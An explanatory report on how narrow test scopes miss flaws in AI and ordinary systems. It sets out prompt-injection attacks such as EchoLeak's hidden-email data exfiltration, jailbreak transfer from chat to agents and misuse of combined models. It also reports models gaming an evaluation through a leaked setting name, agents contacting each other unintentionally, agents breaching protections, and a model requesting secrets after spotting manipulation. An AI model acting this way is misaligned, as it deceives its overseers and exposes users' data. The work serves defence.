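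In internal testing, OpenAI staff noticed agents communicating with other agents that were working for the same user in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The card reports several measurements of unintended contact between agents, but OpenAI states that none of them covers this case. A customer who runs several agents at once therefore knows to test for it.

### Safety findings, security findings and findings that are neither

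Companies often separate safety findings from security findings, and each programme has its own criteria for what counts. Microsoft's red team handles both, treating stolen data, leaked credentials and prompt injection as security matters, and hate speech or content about self-harm as safety matters. A programme that accepted only security findings would exclude a case in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed user, because no data has leaked and no one has broken in.

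On its own, OpenAI's outside jailbreak testing would miss security flaws outside the model. The company judges a jailbreak's severity first by how much prohibited help it unlocks, then by how much of its ability the model keeps. A server flaw that exposed customers' conversations would unlock no prohibited help, so it would get no rating on this scale. OpenAI's security staff could still deal with such a flaw, but the jailbreak testers had no reason to look for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a real attack of this type, in which researchers used the lengths of the pieces of text sent to reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The attack used no weakness in the model, and only a more secure way of sending the data could stop it.

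Some findings involve neither harmful content nor a way in for intruders. During AISI's work on Astra, the connection available to ordinary users often failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long simulated hacking tasks. AISI had intended to use these summaries to monitor the model during hacking tests. If they also go missing in deployment, anyone who relies on them will lose much of their evidence.

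Another case involved a test of whether models could predict which proteins would bind to a target. Each question offered five candidates, and the model wasn't supposed to know how many were correct. Some interim versions inferred the number from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included the words "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading transcripts and decided to retire the test partly because of it. The flaw could have distorted a measurement that OpenAI used to judge dangerous capabilities, though it didn't directly endanger customers. People running a jailbreak programme or a penetration test of the product would have had no reason to examine the test environment.

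### What companies promise to look for

Companies' safety frameworks shape these scopes before testing begins. A framework is a company's published policy for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

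The scores for identifying risks were also low, with a median of 16%. They covered how companies classify known risks, search for unknown ones (which the researchers link to open-ended red teaming) and work out how a risk could lead to harm. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find unknown risks. Their frameworks tended to start from fixed categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A red team that takes its scope from such a list has no instruction to look for dangers the list omits.

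Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Google explains that early research pointed to these four areas as the most likely sources of severe risk, which is a reason to include them. To justify excluding other risks, a company would also have to say which ones it considered and why it set them aside.

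The grades measure what companies promise in writing, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ and that scoring involves judgement. All of them worked at SaferAI, and they adapted their criteria from an earlier proposal that shares at least one author with the study. That proposal draws on aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so a low percentage partly reflects a demanding standard. The near-zero scores on unknown risks depend less on that standard, because a framework either commits the company to looking for such risks or doesn't.

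A company may still do more than its framework requires. Microsoft, one of the twelve, has a red team that explores unfamiliar harms. In one operation, the team connected a language model to speech software to see whether the combination could run a voice scam without human help. But a company that hasn't publicly committed to such work can drop it when a deadline approaches, and outsiders may never notice.

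### Tests that companies don't publish

The dashes in the table mark what the published accounts leave out, but companies do more than they publish. OpenAI describes its section on Astra's safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that might help attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the company's redaction policy and lists sandboxing during training and evaluations among the company's safeguards. Either company may also have hired penetration testers for its servers and kept the results private. Such tests could fill many of the table's gaps, including the empty firmware column.

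## Why can each part pass its test and the whole system fail?

Even if private tests filled every gap in that table, so that each component had been tested, the system could still fail, because many attacks need more than one component. An attacker starts from something they can reach, such as a document, and has to get to something they want, such as customers' records. Testers can find that path only if the test's scope includes every component along it, or if the organisers let them treat the steps they can't take as already done.

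For example, stealing the bank's data with an altered document involves four of the six components: the document store, the model, the application, and the tools with their credential. Testers who may attack only the first three can see the model request another customer's record, but they won't find out whether the request would succeed. If they may attack only the tools, they have no reason to expect such a request. Real attackers have no such limits, and Sinha and colleagues point out that they ignore the distinction between AI and ordinary software and exploit whichever part is weakest.

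An assumed breach can make up for a missing component. The organisers grant the testers an early success, and the testers examine what follows. The tools team, for example, could start with full control of the assistant's requests and see which records it can open. For tests that imitate the best-resourced states, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes granting an insider's credentials, physical access to a site, or network access that stands in for an undiscovered software flaw. Such a test doesn't show that an attacker could complete the first step. The bank would still need evidence from the AI team that an altered document can make the assistant produce those requests, and someone would have to read the two reports together.

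### Counting pairs of components

Dividing a system between teams can leave many combinations of components untested. Suppose an AI team tests the model, the application and the document store, while a security team tests the tools, the servers and the firmware. These six components form 15 pairs, because each pairs with five others and this counts every pair twice (6 × 5 ÷ 2). If each team tests only the pairs within its own scope, each covers three, and the remaining nine go untested.

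| Arrangement | Pairs inside one scope | Pairs left over |
|---|---|---|
| One team tests all six components | 15 | 0 |
| Two teams test three components each | 6 | 9 |
| Two teams, and the security team drops the firmware | 4 | 11 |

A team with three components covers three pairs. When the security team drops the firmware, its two remaining components form only one pair. Excluding one of the bank's six components therefore loses a third of the pairs its tests covered. The tests cover a smaller share of longer paths. Six components form 20 groups of three, and the two teams cover only 2 of them even with the firmware included.

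Some pairs are riskier than others. The model and the tools constantly exchange requests, so an attacker who controls one can immediately try to misuse the other. The document store and the firmware barely interact, and an attacker would normally have to go through the servers to get from one to the other. The bank could therefore reduce its risk without testing more pairs. If one team took the model, the application and the tools, and the other took the documents, the servers and the firmware, they would still cover 6 pairs, but one of them would now be the model and the tools.

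The number of pairs also depends on how the components are listed. If the bank listed the application's filters separately, it would have seven components and 21 pairs, with no change in its exposure. Including a pair in a scope permits testers to examine it but doesn't ensure that they will. A single team with all six components in scope and 30 days would have two days for each pair. Some harmful sequences involve only one component. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an experiment in which individually harmless tool calls combined into harmful sequences in over 90% of attacks.

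Drawing the attack paths is more informative than counting pairs. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, does this for a scenario in which an agent's shared memory contains a dormant instruction to destroy data. An email sent months later activates the instruction, and the agent has the credentials to delete both the files and the backups. Deleting the email or replacing the model leaves the instruction in memory. Matsuoka looks for sets of controls that together block every path, because a control on one path leaves the others open.

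Separate experiments have demonstrated the individual steps, but Matsuoka found no public record of the complete attack in evidence up to 5 August 2026. Matsuoka also warns that success in several experiments does not prove the steps would work in sequence. Likewise, two flaws in neighbouring components give the bank reason to test the path between them, but an attacker may be unable to reach the second from the first.

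### Assumptions and guarantees

Every test result depends on conditions outside the tested part. The result supports a guarantee about one component, but the guarantee holds only if certain assumptions about the other components are true. For the bank's assistant, these might be:

| Tested part | Guarantee | Assumption about the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It refuses to look up other customers' records | The application's instructions and tools don't weaken its refusals |
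| Application | It forwards only properly formed requests | The model asks only for the current customer's record |
| Tools and credentials | They reject anyone without a valid credential | The application uses the credential only for the current customer |
| Servers | They have no known flaws that outsiders can reach | The software inside the network sends no hostile commands |

Each guarantee can be true while the system remains unsafe. The application's testers assume that the model requests the right record, and the tools' testers assume that the application has checked the request, so nobody checks it. A boundary gap opens wherever one team relies on a property that no other team has tested. The bank could close this gap if the tool compared each request with the customer who is logged in, because the tool would then no longer depend on the application or the model. Otherwise, the bank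 would have to test whether the model still requests the right record when someone attacks it.

All four guarantees also assume that the firmware is sound, although it doesn't appear in the table because no one has tested it.

A model can make the same kind of assumption. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mock tools for managing a company's computers and received a prompt meant to talk it out of its safety rules. In its reasoning, the model identified the manipulation and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then wrote that the tools had "their own access controls built in" and requested four secrets, including a production database password. A separate enforcement program blocked the requests, which the researchers note would otherwise have succeeded. If the tools' builders had relied on the model to refuse, neither the model nor the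 tools would have stopped the requests.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities, treats the model as untrusted and makes security depend on a "trusted computing base". This base includes the host's operating system, the sandbox, the written policy, and a reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action the model requests. The design makes the model's mistakes less dangerous only if those other parts work, an assumption the paper states openly. Published AI red-team exercises rarely cover the servers and containers among those parts, so a company that adopted this design and kept its old test scope would leave untested the components it now depends on most.

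### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. The attacker only had to send the user an email containing hidden instructions. If the user later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email, the instructions could make it send confidential information out of the company, without the user clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack and the safeguards it got past.

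| Part | Its job | Its share of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection classifier | Detect hidden instructions in incoming text | It missed instructions that resembled normal business writing |
| Retrieval | Collect material for Copilot's answer | It put an outsider's email alongside internal documents |
| Model | Write the answer | It followed the email and placed confidential data in a web address |
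| Output filter | Remove links to outside sites | It didn't recognise one way of writing a link |
| Chat window | Display the answer | It contacted the address automatically to load an image |
| Browser policy | Allow contact only with approved domains | It allowed a Microsoft Teams service that could pass the request on to the attacker |

Two of the parts in this table, the classifier and the output filter, failed at the jobs Microsoft had given them, and thorough tests of either might have revealed its flaw. The browser policy worked as intended, letting the chat window contact only approved domains. But it relied on approved services not forwarding data elsewhere, and the Teams service did so when it fetched previews of web pages. Separate tests would have shown the policy blocking an unknown site and the Teams service fetching a page as intended. To find the problem, a tester had to follow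 data from Copilot through both.

Fixing only the browser policy would still have left users open to data theft. Reddy and Gujral explain that once the output filter failed, the attacker could already steal data from a user who clicked the link. The last two failures made the click unnecessary.

Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. EchoLeak may have been a scoping failure, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. A test that followed the whole path could plausibly have found the flaw, since Aim Labs did so from outside the company. The danger was also foreseeable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts a similar attack on Copilot that the security researcher Johann Rehberger described in 2024. That attack hid stolen data in a link that the user had to click.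 But Microsoft's red team does test across components, and without a record of what it tried on Copilot, outsiders can't tell whether this path was outside its scope or the testers missed it.

### The same model in a chat and in an agent

Companies that build agents often rely on the model developer's refusal tests, most of which are run in a chat. *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such results carry over to agents by attacking GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, first alone and then inside an agent.

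The researchers drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection, and kept the 38 that GPT-OSS-20B refused when asked directly. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each request over four rounds, using GPT-OSS-20B's replies to improve the next attempt. GPT-4o-mini also judged the replies, and only those with the highest possible harmfulness score counted as successes. The attacks succeeded for 15 of the 38 requests, or 39%.

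For the second part, the team built a sales assistant for an online shop. It had six cooperating agents with memory, web search and a tool for running code. Four ordinary questions from a user produced 29 calls to the model. The researchers saved the context of each call, including the conversation and any tool results, and inserted attacks into those saved contexts.

The researchers began with the 15 prompts that had already worked on the model alone. Presented as messages from the user, these prompts succeeded 57% of the time on average, compared with 42% as messages from the AI and 40% as tool output. The 57% can't be compared with the earlier 39%, because it excludes the prompts that failed against the model alone. If anything, the proven attacks became less reliable inside the agent. Success rates also ranged from 13% to 87% across the 29 calls, depending on where in the agent's work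 the attack arrived.

Next, the team took 15 of the 23 requests that had failed against the model alone and developed new attacks for them inside the agent, over five rounds and with the full context available. On average, these attacks succeeded 46% of the time at calls that involved tools and 37% at other calls. The paper calls the flaws they exploited "agentic-only". Handoffs of a task from one agent to another were among the most vulnerable points, and the success rate there reached 67%.

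"Agentic-only" may be too strong a label. The researchers ran the attacks on the model alone only once per request, for four rounds, so another run might have broken some of the same refusals. Chance clearly mattered, since the successful prompts lost 50–80% of their effectiveness when the researchers reused them in the same context. The judge also scored what the model wrote, not whether the agent then did any damage. And the experiment covered only one kind of agent, with the model set to low reasoning effort. It does show that a list of attacks that work in a chat is a poor guide to what will work in an agent, because the list includes some attacks that fail there and omits some that succeed.

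Research from 2026 supports this conclusion, though no study repeats the experiment exactly. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models then at or near the frontier, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with mock tools for fields such as medicine, finance and law. They recorded whether a model refused in words and whether it made a forbidden tool call in the same interaction. Even when instructed to check that each action was authorised, the models did both in 219 interactions, about 5% of those run with that instruction. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the interactions where it refused in words, compared with 7% for Claude.

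Claude's lower rates don't necessarily mean it was better at telling safe calls from unsafe ones, because with neutral instructions it made no tool calls in 74% of interactions. In interactions with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. The benchmark is also strict, because in most fields it counts any call to a tool that holds sensitive data as forbidden, even if a real system would have blocked the call.

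In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A tester who counted only unsafe actions would mistake this inactivity for good judgement.

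One possible cause is how applications describe tools to a model. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% as an agent. When they added the parts of the agent's instructions one at a time, the tool descriptions changed the model's internal activity the most. Applications usually write these descriptions in a structured format meant for software. Rewriting them as plain text restored much of the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but keeping the format and replacing the words with nonsense did not. Having models judge each request against plain-text descriptions before using any tools raised the average refusal rate across four models from 24% to 71%. At the bank, a programmer who changed only the format of the tool descriptions could therefore make the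 model's earlier test results obsolete.

Other papers report similar results. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports weaker refusals with tools in both open and proprietary models that work with images. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) finds a partial link between refusing in text and refusing to use a tool, with a strength that varies by model. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the largest difference, with violations rising from 0% in a chat to as much as 85% with tools. But the comparison counts harmful operations, and a model without tools has little opportunity to carry one out, so the 0% is weaker evidence of safety in chat than it appears.

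The models named in these studies are all older than GPT-6 Astra, and the gap may be smaller in the newest models. The gap also varies too much for a company to account for it by subtracting a standard amount from a chat result, so the bank would have to measure refusals in its own application.

### Combinations of safe models

An attacker can also combine models from different developers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers with access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that often complies but is less capable. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless part of a task to the strong model and the easy, harmful part to the weak one. The strong model's safeguards work as intended, since it never receives a harmful request.

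In one experiment, the researchers tried to get models to write programs that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw. They tested 300 combinations of a programming task and a flaw, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus each succeeded in no more than about 3% of cases alone, but in 43% together. Splitting the task between two calls to the same model didn't have this effect, so the gain came from combining different abilities. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus.

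These models are now several generations old, and a language model judged the results. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) extends the earlier work but doesn't repeat its experiments on newer models. In this paper, researchers trained open models on a frontier model's answers to harmless questions and found that this brought out dangerous abilities. After the training, an attacker needs only the open model, so the frontier developer can't stop later misuse by closing the attacker's account.

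A developer's threat model can easily omit this risk, because it usually covers only what someone could do with the developer's own product. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations of models and continuing after release, since any new model from another company could make an old one more dangerous. Their results also show that even a model that refused every harmful request could contribute to harm.

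### Should testers concentrate on the model or the system?

Advocates of system-level testing argue that a model can't be judged safe or unsafe on its own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety depends on the context in which people deploy a model, an argument that Jones and colleagues cite. For instance, a bank or a fraudster could ask a model to write a message asking customers to confirm their details. The model may receive the same request from both, and only information from outside the model, such as who holds the account, could distinguish them.

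*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model from the product built on it, and the product from the system, which also includes monitoring, staff and users. Two functions can be safe separately but harmful together. In the paper's example, an assistant may be allowed to create and save a sensitive image, and it may have an email tool with many proper uses, but emailing the image to certain people would be harmful. Scale AI, the company where the researchers work, compares this to household cleaners that become dangerous when mixed.

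Majumdar and colleagues want testers to use what they know about where a model will operate to design its tests, and to re-examine the system when they find flaws in the model. They acknowledge that this is hard to organise, that methods from computer security may not suit systems whose behaviour varies by chance, and that testers still need better tools for tracking a flaw across several components. Their underlying concern has broad support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that systems which behave safely in simple settings can often fail in more complex ones. It also says that red teaming is particularly difficult when several agents interact.

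A good argument for working on the model is that one improvement can block many attack paths at once, including paths that no tester has thought of. If Copilot had ignored the instructions in the email, the EchoLeak attack would have failed despite any flaws in the filter, the chat window or the browser policy. Suppose 10% of altered documents fool the bank's model, and half of the resulting requests get past the application and the tools, so the attacker succeeds 5% of the time. If only 0.1% of altered documents fooled the model, the attacker's success rate would fall to 0.05% without any other change.

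According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), simple jailbreaks increasingly fail as models improve, but attackers who adapt to each refusal remain a credible threat. Even if each altered document had only a 0.05% chance of working, someone who planted 1,000 of them at the bank would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent. A better model also doesn't stop an intruder who breaks in through the servers and takes the credential directly.

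*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against using the model as the only barrier to attacks. It accepts that better models can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that controls around the model cost money and can make an agent less useful. But instructions in ordinary language can be ambiguous, and a small change in the input can change the model's decision. A reference monitor checks the requested action against a fixed rule, regardless of how the model reached its decision. The paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to reliably turn a user's open-ended request into such rules. It also considers the objection that a sufficiently capable model will break through whatever surrounds it, as OpenAI's agents did during internal evaluations in 2026. It answers that the protections in that case were incomplete, which is a reason to test them as well as the model.

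The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a claim that a model is robust also needs evidence from the system. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 58% to 3% with no change to the model itself, so a developer who wants to rely on robustness has to measure it with the tools and instructions customers will use.

System-level tests can't replace tests of the parts, however. Wang and colleagues advise also testing each safeguard separately, because a strong one can hide a weakness in another. If the bank's input filter caught every altered document during a system test, the bank wouldn't learn what the model does with a document that gets through, and might find out only after someone replaced the filter.

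## What has penetration testing shown about excluded systems?

Penetration testers dealt with excluded systems long before anyone red-teamed a language model, and some have published step-by-step accounts of what they found. Two come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which tests other organisations' networks by imitating real attackers. In both tests, CISA's red team used routes that a narrower scope could easily have excluded.

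### A forgotten web shell

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test of about three months at an unnamed American critical infrastructure organisation, carried out at the organisation's request. CISA published the account in coordination with the organisation. The testers started without inside knowledge and tried to reach sensitive business systems unnoticed. They later triggered 13 events, including a simulated ransomware attack, to see how the organisation would respond.

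The team first sent tailored phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious files, but a security product the team hadn't known about blocked both. The team then searched the organisation's internet addresses and found a web server running old software with a known flaw. The server also contained a web shell, a small program that lets someone run commands remotely, and the team used it to get in.

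CISA attributes the web shell to "a third party's previous security assessment" in its summary, but to a vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them, in its detailed narrative. The organisation's contacts considered the programme only a likely source, and its defenders hadn't known the web shell existed. The web shell was therefore probably left over from an earlier search for flaws by outsiders, but CISA doesn't establish who installed it.

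The web server was in a buffer zone facing the internet, and the organisation hadn't properly separated its internal network from that zone. From the server, the team could read a shared file store containing the home directories of hundreds of users, because the organisation had switched off a default protection to suit a few old systems. The team copied 61 private login keys and a Windows password. Two of the accounts they gained had full control of hundreds of servers. About two weeks after getting in, the team took over a domain controller, a machine that manages logins for the Windows network.

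The testers then reached several sensitive systems and opened a control panel for industrial equipment, but found no path to the network where the equipment ran. With little time left, they didn't explore the panel further. A team with another month might have found a path, so the testers' failure to find one is only weak evidence that the equipment was safe.

The organisation knew about the old software but had not fixed it. Its security staff had warned management, who accepted the risk. After a participant in the disclosure programme exploited the flaw, the staff installed a web application firewall but left it only monitoring traffic. CISA faults the leadership for misjudging how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do. Testing the web server alone would have confirmed a flaw the leadership had already been warned about, but would not have shown that an attacker could use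 it to reach hundreds of other servers.

### Trust links between federal organisations

CISA also spent about eight months in 2023 testing a large federal agency. For five months the red team imitated a foreign state's hackers without warning the defenders, and for the other three it helped them improve their detection.

The team used a known flaw in an unpatched web server to take over a group of servers running the Solaris operating system. They couldn't get from there into the agency's Windows network because they had no Windows credentials. Meanwhile, a phishing email gave them control of a Windows workstation. They found an open file share containing a list of passwords left by a former employee, including those of two powerful accounts that nobody had updated in more than eight years. They used these accounts to eventually gain full control of the Windows network. They then showed that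 an intruder with Windows credentials could cross from the Solaris servers into the Windows network unnoticed.

Separate tests of the two networks would have missed that crossing. The Solaris testers would have reported that they got stuck, and the Windows testers would have had no reason to start from a Solaris server. CISA thinks a real attacker could probably have crossed by guessing weak passwords or buying stolen ones.

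The agency's Windows network also had trust relationships with the networks of several other federal organisations, which let accounts from one network use parts of another. The team cracked the password of an account at one partner, but the account had too few privileges for them to go further. That partner also had a trust relationship with a second partner, where the team cracked an administrative account's password and reached a machine.

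According to CISA, regular assessments rarely identify or test such paths because of network ownership, legal agreements and suppliers' secrecy. CISA has an unusual advantage because US law lets it look for vulnerabilities in federal systems with or without the agencies' authorisation. A private firm that followed the same paths without every partner's consent would risk the kind of arrest the testers in Dallas County faced.

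The agency's security centre didn't detect CISA's red team during the covert phase. System administrators had investigated odd network behaviour for weeks, but the centre didn't know about their work. The defenders also left one kind of outgoing traffic unmonitored because they believed their parent organisation was watching it. They were used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular techniques, and CISA's team used different ones that got past nearly all their detection rules. The earlier exercises had in effect excluded unfamiliar methods, even if they covered the same machines.

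The table compares what narrower scopes would probably have found and missed in these two tests.

| Narrower scope | Probably found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organisation: public web server only | The old software and the web shell | The login keys and the route into the Windows network |
| Federal agency: Solaris servers only | The unpatched web server and weak passwords | The Windows password list and the partners |
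| Federal agency: Windows network only | The password list and the old passwords | The unpatched web server and the crossing from Solaris |
| Federal agency: all its own systems | Everything up to the trust links | The route into the partner organisations |

The two CISA accounts show in detail how a flaw in one system can matter mainly because it gives an attacker access to others. CISA publishes such accounts to teach lessons, so these two can't show how often narrow scopes miss serious flaws.

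### Exclusions under the payment card standard

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires companies that handle payment cards to justify leaving a system out of scope. The June 2024 version was still current two years later, when the Council asked for comments on it in its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026).

The scope covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, systems with unrestricted connections to them, and anything else that could affect the data's security. If a company hasn't divided its network adequately, the whole network is in scope. To leave a system out, the company must:

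1. separate it from the card systems so well that it couldn't affect the data's security "even if that component was compromised"
2. record why the environment is out of scope, and review the whole scope at least once a year and after significant changes
3. have qualified, independent testers attack the separation at least once a year and after any change to it

Requirement 11.4.5 sets the yearly test, and requirement 11.4.6 makes service providers repeat it at least every six months. The Council confirmed the six-month interval in *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025). The standard sets a shorter interval for providers because they tend to have larger networks that change more often, and because an intruder at one provider may be able to reach many of its customers.

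Testers can run the test by starting from an excluded part of the network and scanning for any card system within reach. In its *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017), the Council advises companies to assume that everything is in scope until they have verified otherwise. An ordinary penetration test starts from the opposite assumption. A check like the Council's would probably have exposed the route from the infrastructure organisation's web server to its internal network, even if the server had been excluded.

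Since 31 March 2025, Requirement 11.4.7 has obliged hosts that serve several customers to either show a customer evidence of penetration tests on the infrastructure it rents or promptly let the customer run its own. Hosts may redact parts of the results, but what remains must prove that the tests met the standard. For its card systems, the bank from the earlier example could therefore demand evidence or a chance to test, instead of relying on its cloud host's assurances. But the requirement covers only external tests, so the results might include nothing about the firmware.

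An excluded payroll server could pass the separation test and still have flaws that expose employees' salaries. The Council warns companies not to leave excluded systems unprotected. It also acknowledges in *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) that cloud systems and changing networks make it harder to define a scope and keep systems apart.

### The breach at Capita

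In March 2023 an attacker stole data on 6,656,037 people from Capita, a British outsourcing company whose services include pension administration. Capita held about 90% of these records on behalf of other organisations, so for those clients the breach came through a supplier.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reconstructed the attack on Capita in its *Penalty Notice* (2025). An employee's device downloaded a malicious file at 07:52 on 22 March, and Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert eight minutes later. By 12:21 the attacker was using an administrator's account on another machine. Capita took 58 hours to act on the alert and isolate the device, although its target was one hour. The attacker then explored the network, copied nearly a terabyte of data on 29 and 30 March, and deployed ransomware the next day.

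The ICO fined Capita £14 million. It found that systems processing millions of records had a penetration test when they went into service and none after that (*Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people*, 2025). The test results also stayed within individual business units. A legal summary on Mondaq adds that Capita didn't address risks to its wider network everywhere they applied. Capita admitted the infringements as part of a settlement, which makes these findings stronger evidence than if it had disputed them.

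The Capita breach was mainly a failure to fix known weaknesses, made worse by the slow response to the alert, rather than a scoping failure. The answer to the first two of the three questions is yes, because the systems were outside any penetration test after their first one, and a later test could plausibly have found the weaknesses that let the attacker gain privileges and move through the network. The third question asks whether the flaw had escaped all other testing. It had evidently been noticed, since Capita had received warnings about those weaknesses on at least three occasions and hadn't fixed them.

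Capita's clients relied on a company whose own units didn't share their test findings. If a pension fund had asked whether Capita had tested its systems, Capita could have truthfully said yes. To discover the danger, the fund would have had to ask when each test took place, what testers found and which problems Capita had fixed.

### How often do breaches begin outside the scope?

The PCI Security Standards Council's 2017 guidance describes a "common pattern" in which attackers enter through systems that a company considers out of scope and work their way towards card data. In *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, Troy Leach, the Council's chief technology officer, says this happens because such systems get less oversight and have fewer security controls. Neither he nor the guidance gives figures for these claims. The Council writes the standard and has an interest in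 making companies take it seriously, while companies have an interest in keeping the scope small because they pay for compliance.

To measure how often this happens, researchers would need to know where the attacker got in and what the victim's latest test had covered. Investigators can often work out the entry point, though Capita never confirmed how the malicious file reached the employee's device. The test's scope is harder to learn because companies rarely publish it.

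Even an accurate percentage could mislead, because it doesn't account for how many machines were excluded. Suppose a group of companies has 1,000 machines, of which 100 are in scope, and 8 of their 10 breaches begin on the other 900. The excluded machines account for 80% of the breaches, but their rate is only about 0.9 breaches per hundred machines, compared with 2 per hundred for the tested ones. Even these rates wouldn't show whether testing helped, because the tested machines might be more attractive to attackers or more exposed to the internet. The evidence from CISA and the Council supports the claim that attackers use excluded systems to reach valuable ones, but not any particular estimate of how often they do.

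### From networks to models

Much of this applies directly to AI systems. The bank's servers, containers, tools and credentials are ordinary parts of a computer system, and an intruder could move between them as CISA's team did. The bank could also apply the card standard's test to any part it wants to exclude, by asking whether an attacker who fully controlled that part could get at customers' records.

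A scan for network connections wouldn't always answer that question. Suppose a firewall prevents the document store from contacting the account tools. A tester who scanned from the store would find no connection to the tools and might conclude that the bank could safely exclude the store. But an attack through an altered document could still work, because the firewall wouldn't block text that the system is supposed to carry.

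Testers can also list a network's addresses. A company with a block of 65,536 addresses can scan them all and compare the machines that respond with its inventory. The inventory may be wrong, and it won't include something like a forgotten web shell, but testers can finish checking it. They can't finish checking a model's behaviour. A model that reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 could receive 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different messages of just 20 pieces. Most would be nonsense, but there would still be far too many meaningful ones to list.

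A scope for a model has to describe behaviour by category, and the boundaries of those categories are vague. A bank can identify an excluded server by its address, but if it excludes tax advice, two testers may disagree about whether that covers a question on moving savings into a spouse's account.

Retesting is also harder to schedule for a model. A firewall normally keeps blocking a connection until someone changes a setting, and the card standard requires a new test when that happens. The bank's assistant can behave differently after its supplier updates the model or a programmer rewords a tool description, but a rule about network separation would not require a new test after either change.

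## What do model tests miss in servers, software and suppliers?

When a customer asks the bank's assistant about a payment, her question passes through a lot of software besides the model. An inference server in a container receives the question and runs the model on it. The server loads third-party libraries and logs the conversation in a database. Some suppliers' staff may also be able to log in to parts of the system.

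Testers can't find most flaws in servers, software and suppliers by prompting the model, because its replies look the same whether or not the log database has a password. They can sometimes have an agent examine its own server if it can run code, but then they are testing the system as well as the model.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define the AI supply chain in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, as everything needed to build, deploy and operate an AI system, from training data and model weights to libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. They warn that a compromise of one shared part can endanger otherwise unrelated organisations.

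### The inference server

An inference server loads a model into memory, queues requests and returns answers. A large model may need several machines, which exchange data over internal connections that customers never use. Some servers don't require a password, so strangers can run the model at the owner's expense. Others accept data from the internal connections without checking it. Customers' prompts arrive as text by a different route, so testing with prompts, however many, wouldn't show how the server handles a malicious message from another machine.

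Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks, found misplaced trust of this kind in several inference servers. In 2024 its researchers noticed that Meta's Llama Stack accepted data in Python's "pickle" format over connections that required no login. Pickle data can include instructions that Python runs when it loads the data, so anyone who could reach the connection could run their own code on the server. Meta switched to a safer format that October.

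The researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Programmers had copied it from project to project, and the vulnerable SGLang file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo published the pattern in 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. It also found thousands of connections of the same general type open to the internet, some clearly on working inference servers, but didn't say how many were vulnerable.

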